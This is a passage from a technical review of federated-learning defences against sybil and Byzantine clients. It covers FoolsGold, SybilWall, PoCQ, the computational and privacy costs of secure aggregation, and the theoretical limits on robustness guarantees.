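Pardoning, FoolsGold's own remedy, restored most of the honest client's influence in the network-traffic test. But it helps whichever client has the lower maximum similarity, honest or not. In the three-client example, it helps C, which did not need it, and lowers the rescaled score of A and B from 0.30 to 0.18.

For distance-based rules, Dang and colleagues describe two ways of making honest updates look more alike before the server compares them. Nearest-neighbour mixing replaces each update with an average of the updates closest to it. Bucketing averages small random groups of updates and passes the group averages to the robust rule. Both help only partly, and bucketing lets one attacker corrupt a whole group's average. If four of 20 clients are attackers and the server puts clients into pairs, the attackers can contaminate up to four of the ten pairs,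 so the share of bad inputs can double from 20% to 40%.

Wu and colleagues try to tell rare data from wrong labels using two measurements. Each client reports the model's error on its data and a dispersion score, which measures how clearly the model separates the client's examples into classes, without using their labels. Rare data should give a high error and a low dispersion score, because the examples are hard to classify. If both the error and the score are high, the labels are probably wrong.

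The server uses these two numbers to sort clients into three groups. It favours clients with rare data, while clients with suspect labels either do not take part or train only on examples where the model is confident. The method relies on clients to report both numbers truthfully, which is reasonable if they mislabel data by mistake, but not if they are attackers.

Personalised models limit the damage of a wrong decision by letting clients keep different models. Wu and colleagues cite Ditto, which trains a personalised model for each client, as an early attempt to combine fairness with robustness. RFFL's separate models, meant to reward contribution, also helped protect the honest clients it mistakenly expelled. With personalisation, however, the federation gives up the single model it was formed to train, and a client with little data has less to rely on.

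Reversible penalties are useful because the server will sometimes be wrong. When a client's reputation falls too low, PoCQ suspends the client for five rounds the first time, then for 10, 20 and 40. Clients return with their starting reputation.

Across five attacks on non-IID data, PoCQ suspended 4 of 80 honest clients at some point, while VBFL excluded 25 and LBFL 42. However, PoCQ excluded only 8 of 20 attackers, compared with 12 for each of the others. Abed and colleagues consider this acceptable because PoCQ still tests the updates of unsuspended attackers in every round. These tests work against crude attacks such as random noise, where they excluded 93% of malicious updates, but not against LIE.

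Suspension can still make an honest client miss much of the training if its data always look unusual. Under PoCQ's settings, three rejections in a row after the first five rounds trigger a suspension. An honest client that is wrongly rejected every time would be suspended for 5, 10 and then 20 rounds, missing 35 of the 50 rounds in Abed and colleagues' experiments.

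## What do the defences cost in time, memory and privacy?

Weighting rules also use the server's time and memory, but only a little when there are a few dozen clients. This is true even of FoolsGold, which compares every client with every other. FoolsGold also requires the server to recognise each client from one round to the next and to see each client's update, both of which are harder in a large federation.

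### Counting the comparisons

With n clients, FoolsGold computes n(n − 1) / 2 similarities per round, and each takes time proportional to the number of parameters compared. Doubling the clients therefore roughly quadruples the work. FLTrust compares each client's update only with the server's own, so it makes n comparisons and does a short training run on the clean examples. The time to compute the median also grows roughly in proportion to n, because a computer can find the middle of a list without sorting all of it.

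FoolsGold stores its history as one running total per client. The table covers the two deep networks from Fung and colleagues' tests, assuming four bytes per number.

| Clients | Pairs FoolsGold compares | Comparisons in FLTrust | History, SqueezeNet output layer | History, all of SqueezeNet | History, all of VGGNet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 1,225 | 50 | 1 MB | 145 MB | 26 GB |
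| 1,000 | 499,500 | 1,000 | 20 MB | 2.9 GB | 512 GB |
| 10,000 | 49,995,000 | 10,000 | 200 MB | 29 GB | 5.1 TB |

Comparing only the output layer keeps the amount of computation manageable. For 10,000 clients and SqueezeNet's 5,000 output parameters, computing the similarities takes about 250 billion multiplications, which a modern graphics card can do in about a second. Comparing all of VGGNet's parameters would take more than 25,000 times as many.

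Krum also compares every pair of clients, but it uses the whole update, so with SqueezeNet each comparison covers about 145 times as many parameters as FoolsGold's. Residual-based reweighting needs even more computation, because it fits a line for every parameter from the slopes between all pairs of clients. With 50 clients and SqueezeNet, that is about 890 million slopes per round.

### Measured times

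Fung and colleagues timed their unoptimised Python prototype with 10 to 50 clients. FoolsGold itself took less than 1.5 seconds per run, even with 50 clients. Training the small MNIST classifier on a CPU took less than twice as long with FoolsGold as with plain federated learning. Training the face classifier on a GPU took much longer than FoolsGold's comparisons, so the slowdown was negligible.

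If the full 1.5 seconds grew in proportion to the number of client pairs, the same code would take about 10 minutes for 1,000 clients and 17 hours for 10,000. Better code would be much faster. Fung and colleagues point to known methods for finding vectors with similar directions without checking every pair, but did not try them.

The *SoK* benchmark reports much larger slowdowns. It measured each defence's time per round on evenly split MNIST, as a multiple of the time for plain averaging.

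| Defence | Time relative to plain averaging |
| --- | --- |
| DeepSight, which clusters clients and probes their models with random inputs | 1,710,000× |
| FoolsGold | 1,634× |
| DnC | 735× |
| Auror | 194× |
| Median, Krum, Multi-Krum and similar rules | 15× to 53× |

These multiples look worse than they are because the baseline, averaging, is so fast. Averaging 50 small updates might take a thousandth of a second. FoolsGold would then take about 1.6 seconds, in line with Fung and colleagues' figure, while DeepSight would take almost half an hour per round.

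FoolsGold was much slower than Krum, even though both compare every pair of clients, so the number of pairs cannot explain the difference. *SoK* attributes it to the work of extracting patterns from individual features, but it may also come from the code. At this scale, the implementation matters more than the quadratic growth in comparisons.

### Clients that come and go

In federated learning across phones, the server samples only a few clients per round, so sybils can take part one at a time. Suppose 100 of 10,000 clients are sybils and the server picks 100 clients at random per round. On average one sybil takes part in each round, and about 58% of the rounds that include any sybils include exactly one. If the server compares only the clients in the current round, a sybil that was picked alone is a lone attacker, the case FoolsGold handles worst.

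The server could also compare the chosen clients with the stored histories of absent ones, but that would take about a million comparisons per round instead of 4,950. The histories would also come from different rounds, when the shared model was in different states. Werthenbach and Pouwelse suspect that this makes sybils harder to recognise in larger networks than in one-layer models.

FLTrust and the median need no history, but the median can fail when the server happens to sample too many attackers. If 20% of all clients are malicious and the server picks ten at random, the attackers are a majority in about 0.6% of rounds, and in those rounds they can set the median to whatever they like.

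Clients that return under new names are also a problem for reputation rules. CONTRA gives newcomers full reputation, so a sybil that has lost its reputation can regain it by registering again. If RFFL let an expelled free-rider rejoin with an equal share, the free-rider could keep collecting parameters for most of the training.

Starting newcomers with a low reputation would remove this incentive, but it would also penalise honest clients that join late. Honest clients also come and go for ordinary reasons. Dang and colleagues note that small networked devices may run on batteries, lose their connection or have too little memory for the job.

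Stable identities also reduce privacy. To recognise a returning sybil, the server needs a durable identifier, such as a key built into the device, and it can use the same identifier to link everything an honest phone has sent.

### SybilWall

Without a central server, no single machine would have to store and compare every client's updates. In decentralised learning, each client trains a model, sends it to a few neighbours and averages the models it receives. FoolsGold works unreliably here because each client sees only its neighbours' models. An adversary can attach one sybil to each honest client, so that no honest client sees two sybils to compare.

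SybilWall, which Werthenbach and Pouwelse designed, gets round this by passing information between clients that are not neighbours. In each round, a client takes these steps:

1. It adds its newly trained model to a running total of all its past models and signs the total, so that nobody else can alter it.
2. It sends each neighbour its own total and one total that it has collected from another client. It picks the second at random, favouring clients that are close by in the network.
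3. It runs a modified FoolsGold on all the totals it holds. Totals from distant clients count in the comparison, but only neighbours' models go into the average. Its own model always gets full weight.

A neighbour recovers the latest model by subtracting the previous total from the new one. Each message therefore carries both totals, about twice as much data as sending the model alone.

The tests, on four image datasets, used 99 honest clients with at most eight neighbours each and very uneven data. On Fashion-MNIST, with an average of one sybil connection per honest client, SybilWall was more accurate under label-flipping than plain averaging, FoolsGold, Krum, Multi-Krum and the median. With four sybil connections per honest client, most of these rules failed, but FoolsGold and SybilWall still resisted the attack. On MNIST, adding sybil connections tended to make the attacks less successful.

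Backdoor attacks did better, and their success rate kept rising slowly during training. Werthenbach and Pouwelse suggest stopping training once accuracy has levelled off. Lone attackers also remain a problem.

These results depend on a fairly weak adversary. Werthenbach and Pouwelse assume that it cannot train a separate model for each sybil, so all its sybils send the same model. The network was also fixed, so the tests do not cover clients joining or leaving.

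SybilWall does not fully avoid the quadratic growth in comparisons either. A client that has collected totals from 99 others has 4,851 pairs to compare, and every client in the network repeats much of this work. A client can discard old totals, but then it has less to compare its neighbours with. The totals also expose honest clients more widely, because anyone who receives two consecutive totals from a distant client can subtract them and recover that client's model.

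### Why secure aggregation blocks these defences

*PRoVeFL* (Kasyap, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026) lists attacks that use a client's updates to determine whether a particular record was in its data, infer sensitive properties of the data, or reconstruct training examples. Secure aggregation prevents the server from running these attacks on individual clients.

A simple version of secure aggregation uses random masks. Suppose client A's value is 3 and client B's is 5, and they secretly agree on the random number 40. A adds it and sends 43, while B subtracts it and sends −35. Neither message reveals the client's value on its own, but they add up to 8, the correct total. Real protocols do this for every parameter and also handle clients that disconnect halfway.

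When the server receives only the sum of the client updates, it can still run FedAvg, but it cannot tell whether a sum of 10 came from one client sending 10 or ten sybils each sending 1. FoolsGold's similarities, FLTrust's trust scores and the median all require individual updates, so the server cannot compute them. A rule that adjusts reputations only when the shared model's error rises could still work, because it needs only the combined result.

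Even if the server could compute the weights without seeing the updates, the weighted sum might reveal a client's update. In the earlier example of three honest clients, FoolsGold gave two of them zero weight and the third full weight, so the sum was the third client's update. A private version would need a minimum number of clients with substantial weight in each round.

Differential privacy applied by the clients conflicts less with weighting, because the server still receives each update, with noise added. But Fung and colleagues assume that sybils can ignore the noise rule, and sybils could also exploit it. If honest clients are expected to send noisy updates, a sybil can add noise to look different from its accomplices without the noise being suspicious.

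### Proving that an update is within bounds

One compromise is to keep updates secret but require each client to prove that its update's length and largest single value are below set limits. *Armadillo* (Ma, Karthikeyan and Guo, 2025) does this with zero-knowledge proofs, which convince the server that a statement is true without revealing the numbers behind it.

Each client encrypts its update with its own key, and the server adds up the encrypted updates. A committee of clients (512 in most of the tests) holds pieces of the keys and gives the server only what it needs to decrypt the sum. The server leaves out clients whose proofs fail.

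On a recent laptop chip, the client's part took about 1.1 seconds for roughly 1,000 parameters and 15 seconds for 16,000. For the larger size, each client sent 660 KB, about ten times the size of the update alone. In simulations with 1,000 clients, a full aggregation took 37 to 55 seconds, most of it spent waiting for slow clients. ACORN-robust, an earlier protocol with the same guarantees, took at least 203 to 341 seconds.

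These are small models. If client time keeps growing in proportion to the number of parameters, SqueezeNet would take about 11 minutes per client per round. Ma and colleagues say very large models are outside the system's scope.

The bounds would stop a lone attacker from multiplying its update by a thousand, which FoolsGold does not prevent. They do not limit the number of sybils, so 100 of them can each send an update just inside the limit. Sybils also threaten the protocol's own security, because some clients sit on the committee and the parameters assume that at most 5% of clients are corrupt. An adversary who can open accounts freely could exceed 5%.

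### Comparing encrypted updates

Homomorphic encryption lets a computer add and multiply encrypted numbers without decrypting them, but comparisons take the most computation. Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues (2026) explain in *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* that a program working on hidden numbers cannot take a shortcut that depends on their values, because the shortcut would reveal something about them. Sorting, medians and clustering all rely on such shortcuts.

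PRoVeFL avoids many encrypted comparisons by using several servers, at least one of which must be honest. Clients multiply their updates by a shared secret number r, then encrypt them. The servers compute distances or products on the encrypted values and jointly decrypt only these intermediate results. Because r is positive and the same for every client, it does not change the order of the distances, so the servers can sort them unencrypted.

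Kasyap and colleagues measured the data exchanged with two servers and a model of 100,000 parameters.

| Clients | Krum | Trimmed mean | FLTrust |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.11 GB | 0.06 GB | 0.03 GB |
| 50 | 3.2 GB | 0.8 GB | 0.13 GB |
| 100 | 13 GB | 2.3 GB | 0.26 GB |
| 200 | 26 GB | 5.9 GB | 0.53 GB |

Krum's computation should quadruple when the number of clients doubles, so the figure for 200 clients looks too low, though it is still 50 times FLTrust's. Kasyap and colleagues did not test FoolsGold, but it also compares clients in pairs. Using only the output layer would reduce FoolsGold's computation, but it would still quadruple when the number of clients doubles.

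PRoVeFL took 1.1 seconds to enforce a simple limit on updates for a model with 818,000 parameters. ELSA, which uses two servers, took 18 seconds, and RoFL, which uses one, took 4,742 seconds.

Multiplying by r seems to hide less than it should. In the FLTrust version, the servers decrypt each parameter of a client's update multiplied by r and by the matching parameter of their own update. They know their own update, so they can divide it out wherever it is not zero. This leaves the client's update multiplied by one unknown number, which hides its length but not its direction.

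Other schemes split the information needed to read an update between two servers. In *Efficient Byzantine-Robust Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning via Dimension Compression* (2025), one server holds the masked update and an encrypted copy of the mask, and the other holds the decryption key. Together they compute the update's similarity to a reference without either one seeing the update. *Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning Scheme with Mitigating Model Poisoning Attacks* (2025) describes a comparable exchange for computing the similarity between two clients' encrypted updates, which is the quantity FoolsGold needs. That paper covers weaknesses in such schemes and how to repair them, which suggests the details are easy to get wrong.

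All of these designs fail if the servers secretly cooperate. Ma and colleagues consider this a serious practical objection, because one company usually runs the whole system and has trouble keeping its servers separate.

Compressing the updates reduces the computation these comparisons need. Zhang and colleagues prove that, with high probability, their compression changes pairwise cosine similarities by only a bounded amount. With an error parameter of 0.05, a true similarity of 0.95 would come out no lower than about 0.86. FoolsGold would still give two sybils that similar zero weight if some other client's updates resembled nobody else's, but compression could substantially raise or lower the weights of clients near the cut-offs.

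### Trusted hardware and public proofs

A server can also run the defence inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of the processor that even the machine's owner is not supposed to read. Clients send encrypted updates that only the sealed part can open. Lesaignoux and colleagues cite SEAR as an example. In principle FoolsGold could run there unchanged, without arithmetic on encrypted data. The sealed part would also have to protect the clients' histories, so the memory figures above matter, and the clients have to trust the chip's maker.

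Lesaignoux and colleagues instead defend against a cheating server. Their server publishes zero-knowledge proofs that it correctly computed each client's similarity to the combined update, excluded the clients below the threshold and averaged the rest. The proofs reveal neither the updates nor who was excluded. Making and checking them took minutes at the scale tested, and the defence lost less than 4% accuracy on average under attack. Clients can check the server's calculations, but the server still receives every update unencrypted, so the method doesn't keep their updates private from it.

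## Can any weighting rule guarantee robustness against sybils?

No rule that uses only the clients' updates can guarantee robustness against unlimited sybils that behave like honest clients with different data. Researchers have proved guarantees, but each assumes something about how many clients are bad, how they behave, or what the server knows besides the updates. FoolsGold assumes that sybils resemble one another and honest clients do not.

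### What a robustness guarantee promises

Research on Byzantine clients asks how far they can move the combined update from the average of the honest updates. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, use a definition from *Fixing by Mixing* (2023). The server receives n updates x₁, …, xₙ, and at most f of them, fewer than half, come from Byzantine clients. An aggregation rule F is (f, κ)-robust if, for every set S of n − f updates:

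‖F(x₁, …, xₙ) − x̄ₛ‖² ≤ κ · (1 / (n − f)) · Σᵢ∈ₛ ‖xᵢ − x̄ₛ‖²

Here x̄ₛ is the average of the updates in S, and the right-hand side is κ times their spread around that average. The condition must hold for every possible S because the server does not know which clients are honest. No rule can have a κ below f / (n − 2f).

Suppose four honest clients propose 1, 2, 3 and 4 for a parameter and one attacker proposes 1,000. The honest values have an average of 2.5 and a variance of 1.25. With n = 5 and f = 1, the best possible κ is 1/3, so a rule that achieves it returns a value within √(1.25 / 3) ≈ 0.65 of the honest average. The mean of all five values is 202, and the median is 3.

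κ shrinks in proportion to the share of bad clients for the trimmed mean but not for the median, so the median can miss the honest average even when nobody attacks. In *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) trained a digit classifier with 20 honest clients that held different digits, some much rarer than others. Plain averaging reached 98.8% accuracy, while the median reached 80.4%.

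FoolsGold does not meet the definition for any κ, even with one attacker. If four honest clients send identical updates, their spread is zero, so a robust rule must return exactly that update. FoolsGold would give those four clients no weight and let a fifth client with a different update determine the result, as in the earlier example with three honest clients.

A guarantee for one round is only a step towards a guarantee for the finished model. *Towards Trustworthy Federated Learning with Untrusted Participants* (2025) calls a training algorithm robust if the final model's expected error on the honest clients' data is within a stated amount of the lowest possible error.

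### Backdoors and free-riders within the bound

A rule can keep the combined update close to the honest average and still allow a backdoor. Suppose four of 20 clients are malicious and the honest updates have an average squared distance of 9 from their mean. The best possible κ is 4 / (20 − 8) = 1/3, so the combined update may lie up to √(9/3) ≈ 1.7 from the honest average, in any direction. If a backdoor needs a shift of 0.1 per round in one direction, the attackers can plant it without breaking the bound. Karimireddy and colleagues analyse the model's overall accuracy and do not cover backdoors.

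Free-riders can even improve the result by this measure. If the fifth client in the earlier example does no training and proposes 2.5, a good guess from the previous round, the plain mean equals the honest average and the client still receives the model.

Stopping a targeted attack does not make a rule Byzantine-robust either. In Xu and Lyu's test on evenly split digits, FoolsGold's model never classified a 1 as a 7, but its overall accuracy was no better than guessing. Catching free-riders also does not stop poisoning. A client that trains on 1s labelled as 7s is still training, so checking for signs of training gives no reason to flag it.

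### When there are as many sybils as honest clients

Suppose 20 clients hold images of a handwritten digit with a long upstroke. Ten label the images 1 and the other ten label them 7. All the images are different, so the updates vary as much within one group as within the other.

Suppose ten of 20 clients label a digit as a 1 and the other ten label it as a 7. Either group could be the sybils, and the server receives the same 20 updates in both cases. A weighting rule computes its weights from those updates, so it produces the same model in both cases, and that model is wrong in at least one of them. Choosing at random does not help, because the odds of producing each model are also the same in both cases.

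More sybils make the problem worse. An adversary with 990 sybils against ten honest clients could divide the sybils into 99 groups of ten, each imitating a plausible set of honest clients with its own view of the data. The server would then receive updates from 100 plausible groups, only one of which is honest.

*Approximate Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Distributed Optimization* (2021) shows that if at least half of the clients are Byzantine, no deterministic algorithm can guarantee a final model within any fixed distance of the best model for the honest clients. Learning the weights during training does not remove this limit, and *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights* (2025), which learns them, also assumes a maximum number of Byzantine clients.

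FoolsGold can succeed against a majority of sybils because it treats the more uniform group as the sybils. In the upstroke example, both groups are equally uniform, so FoolsGold has no basis for choosing between them.

FoolsGold needs no limit on the number of sybils, but it relies on them sending similar updates, which the server cannot enforce. Fung and colleagues allow sybils to send any update, and the adaptive attacks they tested exploited this freedom.

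### FoolsGold's convergence theorem

Both versions of the FoolsGold paper include a theorem that training converges at a rate of 1/T² over T rounds. The proof has four steps:

1. Stochastic gradient descent with a constant step size converges at a rate of 1/T².
2. If the sybils' weights go to 0 and the honest clients' weights go to 1, training proceeds as if only the honest clients were taking part.
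3. All the sybils have the same goal, so their running totals approach the same vector, and their similarity rises until their weights reach 0.
4. The honest clients' ideal updates are different enough for all of them to keep full weight.

The second step is sound, but most of what needs proving is in the third and fourth. The third covers only sybils that share a goal and train towards it in the ordinary way, not sybils that send noise, take turns poisoning or pursue several goals at once. The fourth assumes without proof that honest clients' data differ.

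The third step has a gap even for ordinary clones. Fung and colleagues argue that each sybil's running total approaches the change that would take the starting model to the sybils' ideal model, plus an error caused by the honest clients, but they put no limit on that error. If honest clients keep the shared model away from the sybils' goal, the sybils push towards it in every round and their totals keep growing. The conclusion can still hold, because two totals that grow in the same direction become more similar. They also mistakenly require the sybils' similarity to be below the threshold for zero weight, when the formula requires it to be above.

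The rate in the first step does not match the source that Fung and colleagues cite for it. Nemirovski, Juditsky and colleagues (2009), in *Robust Stochastic Approximation Approach to Stochastic Programming*, analyse training on a convex error function, one with no valleys other than the lowest. After N steps of constant size γ, they bound the expected excess error by:

D² / (2Nγ) + M²γ / 2

D is the largest distance from the starting model to any allowed model, and M is an upper limit on the typical size of the noisy gradients. The bound applies to the average of all the models visited during training.

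If γ stays fixed while training continues, the left-hand term shrinks but the right-hand term does not. With D = M = 1 and γ = 0.1, the bound never falls below 0.05. Choosing γ = D / (M√N) in advance balances the two terms and gives a bound of DM / √N. Cutting the bound to a tenth then takes 100 times as many steps, while a rate of 1/T² would require about three times as many.

Nemirovski and colleagues add that, without further assumptions, no method can beat 1/√N by more than a constant factor. They get a rate of 1/N for smoother functions that curve upwards everywhere, but with steps that shrink over time. Constant steps can converge much faster if the gradient noise disappears at the best model, but the FoolsGold proof does not assume this.

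The theorem's wrong rate is a smaller problem than its reliance on FoolsGold's premise about similarity. If the sybils' weights did go to 0 and the honest clients' weights to 1, FoolsGold would converge at the same rate as ordinary training. The theorem shows that FoolsGold works when the premise holds, but it does not guarantee robustness against sybils that violate it.

### Different data set a floor on the error

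An honest majority is not enough for an exact answer when honest clients hold different data. As Karimireddy and colleagues explain, an update that looks "weird" may come from an attacker or from an honest client with unusual data. The server should ignore it in one case and value it in the other, but cannot tell which case it faces. They turn this argument into a lower bound on the expected error of the final model, compared with the best possible one:

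excess error ≥ c · δ · ζ² / μ

Here δ is the share of clients that may be Byzantine, ζ² is an upper bound on the average squared distance between an honest client's gradient and the honest average, and μ measures how sharply the error rises around the best model. The constant c is positive and does not depend on the number of rounds, so longer training cannot remove the floor.

A model with one parameter shows where the formula comes from. Suppose the value 0 best fits the data of 90 clients and the value 10 best fits the data of ten others, and each client's error is half the squared distance from its best value. If everyone is honest, the best model is the average, 1. If the ten are attackers, the best model is 0. Any value the server chooses is at least 0.5 from one of these, so its excess error in that case is at least 0.125. If the ten clients' best value were 20 instead, this minimum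 would be 0.5, four times as high, because ζ² would have quadrupled.

Karimireddy and colleagues also designed the mimic attack, in which attackers copy honest updates, so the server cannot filter out the copies by their content. With five attackers among 25 clients and digits split unevenly across clients, accuracy fell to 37% with Krum and 64% with the median, while plain averaging kept 93%. The researchers' bucketing method, with random pairs, raised accuracy to 53% with Krum and 79% with the median. *Fixing by Mixing* points out that bucketing cannot guarantee an improvement in every round, because an unlucky grouping may not make the inputs any more alike.

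Allouah and colleagues found that different data also lower the share of bad clients that any algorithm can tolerate. They describe the differences between honest clients with two numbers:

average squared distance between honest gradients and their mean ≤ G² + B² · ‖mean honest gradient‖²

G covers the disagreement that remains at the best model, where the mean gradient is zero. B describes how quickly the disagreement grows away from that point. No algorithm can give a guarantee unless f / n is below 1 / (2 + B²). Below that limit, the excess error can still be at least:

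(G² / 8μ) · f / (n − (2 + B²) f)

The table shows how the last fraction grows with the share of bad clients.

| Share of bad clients | B² = 0 | B² = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| 20% | 0.33 | 1.0 |
| 24% | 0.46 | 6.0 |
| 30% | 0.75 | No guarantee possible |
| 40% | 2.0 | No guarantee possible |
| 49% | 24.5 | No guarantee possible |

To test the limit, Allouah and colleagues gave each of ten honest clients a single digit class from MNIST and added one to nine attackers that reversed their updates. They combined nearest-neighbour mixing with four robust rules, including Krum, the median and the trimmed mean. All four failed once there were four attackers, which is more than a quarter of the clients.

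The floor can disappear if the model is large enough to fit every honest client's data perfectly, because all the honest gradients are then zero at the best model, so G is zero. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that training can reach the best model in this case despite some Byzantine clients, and they consider the condition realistic for large neural networks. But the share of attackers must still be small enough for the given B, so this does not help against unlimited sybils.

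### Can the server keep sybils out?

All of these limits depend on the share of bad clients, so the server has a reason to control who joins. Douceur (2002), in *The Sybil Attack*, argued that such control is practically impossible in a large system without a trusted authority to vouch for identities. The argument is about computers that interact only by exchanging messages, as a federated server and its clients do.

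Without an authority, the server can only ask clients to do something that one machine could not do on behalf of several. It could set each client a puzzle that takes a phone one minute of computing. Douceur proves several limits on such tests:

- A machine with the resources of 1,000 phones can pass as 1,000 clients.
- If the server tests clients at different times, a single machine can solve one puzzle after another and register any number of identities.
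- If the server accepts newcomers because existing clients vouch for them, a large enough group of sybils can vouch for an unlimited number of others.

Phones in a federation have unequal resources, and the server can't test them all at once because their owners sign up over months. The server could extend its test over time by asking each client to store a large random file and later checking pieces of it. But the files would have to fill most of a phone's storage to prevent one machine from storing them for many identities.

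Puzzles can still limit the damage. Douceur notes that if each adversary can present g identities, a system that tolerates a fraction φ of bad identities tolerates only a fraction φ / g of bad participants. With g = 10, a rule that tolerates 40% bad identities tolerates only 4% bad participants.

An authority can be a certificate agency, a manufacturer that builds keys into its devices, or the organisation that allocates internet addresses. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* describes trusted certification as the only approach that could eliminate sybils. But someone has to check, usually by hand or in person, that each participant gets only one identity, and revoke lost or stolen identities. That is feasible for 20 hospitals that sign a contract, but much harder for a million phones. A device key proves only that the device is genuine, so an adversary can still buy phones or infect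 other people's.

### Giving the server more to go on

Identity checks make a Byzantine guarantee usable by limiting f. Clean data on the server help in a different way, because the server no longer has to choose between two groups of clients based on their updates alone. In the example with the upstrokes, the server could use a few correctly labelled images to tell which group was right.

FLTrust's proof needs no honest majority. The method in *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering* (Kritharakis, Jakovetic and colleagues, 2025) needs only two honest participants, the server and one client. The paper proves that the final model's error stays within a bounded distance of the best possible, even when the number of attackers is unknown. *FedGuard* (2025) also uses trusted data to get past the one-half limit on the share of attackers.

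*Enhancing Robustness of Federated Learning via Server Learning* (2026) drops the assumption that the server's data match the clients', so the server's dataset may be small, synthetic or distributed differently. The server uses this dataset to filter out harmful updates, so honest clients can form a majority of those that remain even if they started as a minority.

Clean data help the server judge client updates only on the kinds of input they cover. If the server has examples of every digit except 9, and two groups of clients disagree about what a 9 looks like, it still cannot tell which group is right. The server also cannot test for a backdoor trigger it doesn't know about.

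A client could also prove cryptographically that its update came from running the prescribed training on some dataset. This would exclude free-riders that invent updates, but a sybil that trains on wrong labels would pass.

Certified defences guarantee the robustness of individual predictions instead of the combined update. In a simple version, the server divides 100 clients into 20 fixed groups of five, trains a separate model with each group, and lets the 20 models vote on every input. Suppose 15 models label an image as a 7 and five label it as a 1. Each malicious client belongs to one group, so it can change at most one vote. Four malicious clients could reduce the result to 11 against 9, which leaves the answer unchanged, but five could produce a tie. The prediction is therefore certified against any four malicious clients, whatever updates they send, including backdoored ones.

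The drawback is that each model learns from only five clients. If each client held examples of a single digit, no model would learn more than five of the ten digits. The certificate also covers only a limited number of malicious clients, and an adversary that can register five sybils in five different groups exceeds that limit.
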